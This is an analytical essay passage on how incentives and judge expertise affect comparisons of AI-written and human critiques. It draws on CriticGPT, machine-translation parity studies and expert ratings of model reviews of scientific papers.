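Neither contract gave people much reason to find one more bug. Under the group bonus, a participant's pay depended on what the others found, so her own effort earned her nothing, although she may have felt some pressure not to let them down. The completion bonus required finding all three bugs, so finding two paid no more than finding none. In a small pilot, three reviewers had found 4 of a possible 9 bugs in this program. At that rate, 44% per bug, the chance of finding all three is only about 9% if each find is independent. Many people would earn more by leaving early to reduce the time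 charge, and those on this contract did tend to leave earlier and miss more bugs.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a bonus for each valid point. It still suggests that such a bonus could work, because people who spent longer on the program tended to score higher, as in the proofreading task. It also suggests that a badly designed bonus may do worse than a flat fee.

### Could weak incentives explain the short critiques?

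McAleese and colleagues put short reviews first among the reasons contractors lost to CriticGPT. Incentives could plausibly have made those reviews short. If the contractors earned a flat wage, another correct comment earned them nothing extra. A wrong comment might have counted against them, because a supervisor can see a mistake on the page but has to review the program herself to notice an omission. In the formula, b would be close to zero and c would not, so the threshold would be close to 100% and people would report only what they were sure of. The contractors' critiques were short and contained few false alarms, which fits this description.

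The critiques would look the same if the contractors thought they had finished or couldn't see the remaining bugs. A median of 50 minutes per critique doesn't suggest that most of them were rushing, although hourly pay would give them no reason to rush.

The length of the human critiques in CriticGPT's training data is probably weak evidence of how much people write when they have to search for bugs. Those critiques averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for the models' critiques. But the totals work out to about one human critique and three model critiques per question, which matches a stage in which contractors described bugs they had just planted and compared their description with three model critiques. Someone who already knows the answer can describe it briefly.

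Better incentives alone would probably not have reversed the result. The largest difference pay made in the proofreading experiment was about 14 points, well short of the roughly 26 points contractors needed on natural bugs. However, finding bugs in code is very different from finding typos, and a bonus might have done more for people who were holding back comments they had already thought of.

An experiment could test the effect of pay by randomly assigning contractors to an hourly wage, the same wage plus $20 for each valid point, or the same wage with the bonus and a $10 penalty for each false point. All contractors would review the same programs, and judges would assess the critiques without knowing how the contractors were paid. Contractors would also keep a private list, which wouldn't affect their pay, of every problem they suspected and how likely it was to be real. If the bonus made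 the critiques longer but left the private lists unchanged, contractors on a flat wage had been withholding suspicions. If the lists grew too, the bonus had made contractors search harder.

The private lists would also allow a fairer comparison with a model. Researchers could ask the model for probabilities and count only the points that each side gave more than, say, a one-in-three chance of being real. This would work only if both sides' probabilities were reasonably accurate.

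Detecting a 14-point gain would take just under 200 reviews per group, and detecting a 6.5-point gain would take about 800, by the same calculation as for the proposed test of expertise.

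## Do expert judges reach different verdicts?

Researchers who compare human and model critiques choose both who writes the human critiques and who judges the full set. Two groups of judges can read the same critiques and disagree about which are better because they notice different things.

No study appears to have shown the same critiques to experts and non-experts to test whether their verdicts differ. The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers had different groups judge the same translations. The translation systems date from about 2017 to 2020, so the results are useful as historical evidence about judges but provide little evidence about current models.

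### A claim of human parity in translation

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defines "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. The judges were bilingual crowdworkers who scored single sentences in random order.

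Under this definition, poor judges make parity easier to reach. Suppose that competent judges would prefer the human translation in a share W of comparisons, but only a share q of the judgements come from people who can see the difference. The other judgements are coin flips. The human translation's measured win rate is then

qW + (1 − q)/2

Suppose competent judges prefer the human translation 70% of the time, but only 30% of judges are competent and the rest choose at random. The human translation then wins only 56% of comparisons. Researchers would need about 540 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that lead, but fewer than 50 if every judge were competent. With the mixed group of judges, a study of 100 comparisons would probably miss the lead and report parity.

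### What the judges could see

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed the same human and machine translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience. The translators chose the better of two versions of either a single sentence or a whole article. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese original, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

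| Question | Text shown | Human version preferred, ties excluded | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) | No |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) | Yes |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) | Yes |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) | Yes |

Like the crowdworkers before them, the professionals found no significant difference in accuracy between human and machine translations of single sentences. They preferred the human version on accuracy only when they saw whole articles. Judges who see one sentence at a time can't notice inconsistencies between sentences. In one article about an app, for example, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names.

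Expert judges of critiques could have the same problem. An engineer who sees only 40 lines of a program may be unable to tell whether a reported bug is real if that depends on code in another file.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared how two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked translations of the same articles. Both groups could see the neighbouring sentences. The human translation led Microsoft's machine translation by 1.05 points on a rating scale when the professionals judged, and by 0.38 when the researchers did. Only the professionals' result was statistically significant.

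The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13. Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, so even the professionals' agreement was low. There were also only two professionals, which is too few to represent their profession.

Some of the apparent parity came from the choice of test sentences rather than from the judges. About half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were themselves translations from English, which probably made them easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues reanalysed the original crowdworkers' scores using only the sentences first written in Chinese, and found that the crowdworkers had rated the human translations significantly higher.

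Similar claims followed a year later at WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) identified three possible problems with the evaluation: judges saw too little context, had limited translation skill, and relied on a reference translation. He ran a new evaluation that addressed all three and rejected every claim of parity or superhuman performance except one, for English to German. Because the new evaluation addressed all three problems, its overall result doesn't show how much of the change came from the judges.

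### Crowdworkers and professionals on one scale

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, isolated the effect of the judges better. Crowdworkers and professional translators rated the same ten translations of each test set from the 2020 competition, some by people and some by machines, on a scale from 0 to 6. Both groups could see the rest of the document. The table shows where the human translations ranked among the ten.

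| Human translation | Competition's own ranking | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, first | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, second | 4th | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, third | 10th | 5th | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, first | Not ranked | 2nd | 1st |
| Chinese to English, second | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The competition's judges ranked two of the human translations last. Those judges were crowdworkers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

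The crowdworkers' preference for the machine translations looks stronger in the ranks than it was. They mostly failed to tell the translations apart, and only 0.06 points separated second place from seventh in their scores for the Chinese articles.

Crowdworkers were too generous to the German machine translations. They gave the weakest one 4.85, while professionals gave it 3.32. The two groups scored the best human translation similarly, at 5.31 and 5.16. It led the best machine translation by 0.20 points among crowdworkers and by 1.21 among professionals. Freitag and colleagues collected three professional ratings per passage and only one from the crowd, so the professional scores are less noisy, but more ratings wouldn't have made the crowdworkers stricter.

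Translators might prefer the way other translators write, and asking judges to say what is wrong helps to check this. Freitag and colleagues asked a separate group of professionals to mark each error and its severity. A serious error usually counted for five penalty points and a minor one for one, while a purely subjective objection counted for none. These translators also ranked all the human translations above the machine ones, and they ranked the machines in almost the same order as the first group had. Serious errors accounted for 0.94 penalty points per passage in the best machine translation into German and 0.22 in the best human one. Professional taste may still affect what counts as an error, but anyone who knows both languages can check a marked mistranslation.

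### The judges in the CriticGPT study

In the CriticGPT study, the contractors who judged the critiques came from the same pool as those who wrote the human ones. McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody judged their own critique in the evaluation. This was sensible, because contractors who rated their own bug descriptions during training data collection usually gave higher ratings than independent judges did.

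Using one pool suits OpenAI's purpose in one respect, since these contractors were the people who would read the critiques. However, McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor results as critics partly to missing domain knowledge. A contractor who doesn't know a Python library well enough to find a bug may also be unable to recognise a false report of one.

If a critique correctly says that an empty list crashes the program, the judge can confirm it by trying an empty list. Dismissing a false report is harder, because the judge needs to know enough to rule out failures on inputs they haven't tried.

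McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's review of a short encryption program. CriticGPT objected that the program loaded a library under the wrong name and ignored a tag meant to reveal tampering. They note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments is invented, but don't say which. Both objections sound like ordinary security advice, so a judge who has never used the library could easily accept both.

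An invented example shows how a judge's expertise can decide a comparison. A model's critique names four real problems and two false ones, and a contractor's names three real ones. The judge gives a point for each problem he believes and subtracts 1.5 for each he recognises as false.

| False problems the judge recognises | Model's score | Contractor's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | Model |
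| One | 3.5 | 3 | Model |
| Both | 1 | 3 | Contractor |

A judge who distrusts anything unfamiliar will make the opposite error and reject real bugs that only a specialist would know about. This puts whichever critic finds more of those bugs at a disadvantage.

Telling judges about a known bug solves part of the problem, because they don't have to find the main bug themselves. McAleese and colleagues did this for both natural and inserted bugs. It also seems to make verdicts more consistent, since contractors disagreed less over critiques of inserted bugs that came with a description than over critiques of ordinary, poorly rated answers. The description may not explain the whole improvement, though, because the inserted bugs were planted deliberately and were more severe, which may also have made them easier to agree about.

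A description of one bug doesn't help the judge much with the rest of the critique. CriticGPT usually made four comments, so the judge had to check about three without a reference.

Expert judges would have to disagree with the contractors quite often to reverse the result. CriticGPT won 62.8% of comparisons on natural bugs, so experts would have to overturn about one in five of its wins and none of its losses to bring it down to 50%. That seems possible if the contractors missed many of its false alarms, but they did notice that it raised more of them than people did, and they preferred its critiques anyway. On inserted bugs, experts would have to overturn more than a third of its wins to reach 50%.

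OpenAI could check whether expert judges reach different verdicts with little extra work, because the critiques already exist. If specialists judged about 120 of the critique pairs on natural bugs, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a lead as large as the one the contractors saw. Outside researchers can't do this because McAleese and colleagues didn't release their dataset.

### Matching judges to the subject

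Kim and colleagues chose their judges more carefully for the study of *Nature*-family papers. They sent each scientist a list of ten papers and asked which ones the scientist felt qualified to assess. The 45 scientists who took part included 23 faculty members and 9 PhD students. The scientists spent about three hours on each paper and had no training session beforehand.

Specialists caught mistakes that a general reader would probably have missed. One of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist judging this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Ignorance of a field's customs was the weakness the scientists mentioned most, in 54 of 260 comments about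 what the models did badly.

Catching other mistakes took patience more than expertise. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described how its authors had corrected for it. A careful non-specialist could have found that passage. The scientists made 37 comments about models wrongly reporting something as missing.

Matching judges to papers by subject has limits, because a paper can use methods from several fields. One scientist accepted four of the models' criticisms of a biology paper with comments such as "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

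#### How often the scientists agreed

Two scientists independently rated 908 criticisms from 27 of the papers.

| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

AC1, like kappa, adjusts for chance agreement, but the two can differ greatly when nearly every answer is the same. The scientists accepted about 89% of the criticisms as correct. Two people who each said "correct" 89% of the time at random would agree about 80% of the time, which is the chance level used in kappa. The chance level in AC1 is about 20%. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 and describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect.

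That description is too generous if the aim is to identify false criticisms. From the published figures, we can count how often the second scientist agreed when the first rejected a criticism.

| Criticisms written by | Both accepted | One accepted, one rejected | Both rejected | Chance that a rejection was confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 470 | 87 | 11 | 20% |
| Models | 273 | 42 | 25 | 54% |

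When a scientist rejected a human reviewer's criticism, the other scientist usually thought the criticism was correct. This may be partly because the instructions told scientists to reject any criticism they found unclear or even slightly doubted, and people differ in how readily they doubt. The scientists agreed more often when rejecting the models' criticisms, perhaps because more of these rejections concerned facts that both could look up in the paper.

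The models look worse relative to people when a criticism counts as wrong only if both scientists rejected it. When a rejection by either scientist is enough, 13.5% of the models' criticisms were wrong and 9.6% of people's, so the models were wrong 1.4 times as often. When both must reject it, the rates are 7.4% and 1.9%, so the models were wrong nearly four times as often. Some of the criticisms that both rejected may still be arguable, but single ratings seem to have made people and models look more alike than they were, as the crowdworkers did with the translations.

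The scientists agreed least about significance, which is also where GPT-5.2 gained its lead over the top-rated human reviewers. Random disagreement would tend to hide such a lead rather than create one. But a lead could arise if the scientists shared a preference for a certain kind of criticism, or if they knew who had written it.

#### Could the scientists tell who wrote what?

The scientists knew which reviews the models had written because the rating sheet labelled them as AI. Scientists who distrusted chatbots might have rated these reviews lower, while those impressed that a model had read the code might have rated them higher. The published results don't show which happened more.

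Removing the labels wouldn't have hidden the source of the criticisms, because every model-written one had a stated main point, a list of criteria and quotations with comments, while the human ones were ordinary paragraphs. Kim and colleagues would also have had to put all the criticisms into one format. Even that might not have worked, since the physicists who judged research proposals written to a common template still recognised most of the model-written ones.

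### Models as expert judges

Expert judges are expensive, so Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could replace them. When judging correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer as the first scientist 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second scientist did. GPT-5.4 matched the first scientist's answer 82.0% of the time.

Overall agreement does not show the errors that matter most here. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected. One was a model's claim that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because of "the identifiability problem inherent in compositional data". The problem is real, but the paper's method dealt with it. GPT-5.4 seems to have made the same kind of mistake as a judge who accepts a technical claim they can't check.

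Kim and colleagues also conclude that GPT-5.4 was stricter with people's criticisms than with models', but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 6.2% of the human criticisms that both scientists had accepted, compared with 4.4% of the models'. It wrongly accepted 3 of the 11 human criticisms that both had rejected, compared with 10 of the models' 25. Neither difference is statistically significant.

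When judging significance, pairs of model judges gave the same answer 85% to 89% of the time, but the models agreed with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time. Using several models therefore doesn't provide several independent opinions, and a panel of them could be unanimous and still disagree with most specialists.

### Which safeguards help

A reference error is probably the best safeguard when researchers can get one, because it gives judges some of the knowledge they lack and makes their verdicts more consistent. Researchers also need to check the critic's other claims. If it is too expensive to have specialists judge every critique, they could do this for a sample, and having two specialists check each critique would show which rejections are disputed.

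Separate scores show readers which qualities a lead depends on, though they don't make judges more knowledgeable. Someone who cares mainly about false alarms can see that GPT-5.2 did worse than the top-rated human reviewers on correctness, which a single preference would have hidden. Researchers can hide the source of each critique with little effort if they plan for it, and they can ask judges to guess the source afterwards to check whether the hiding worked.

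Researchers can also test the judges. Läubli and colleagues scrambled the words in some translations to catch people who weren't paying attention, and recruited an extra translator after one judge did badly on these items. A study of critique could include criticisms that specialists already know to be true or false. If judges accept a share s of the true ones and a share f of the false ones, then

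measured difference in precision = (s − f) × true difference

If the scientists' joint verdicts are taken as the truth, GPT-5.4 accepted about 94% of true criticisms and 36% of false ones. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, a critic who is right 90% of the time would appear only about 18 percentage points more precise than one who is right 60% of the time. Researchers could correct for this if each critic's false claims are about equally convincing. If a model's false claims are more convincing than a person's, the model will still look better than it is after the correction.
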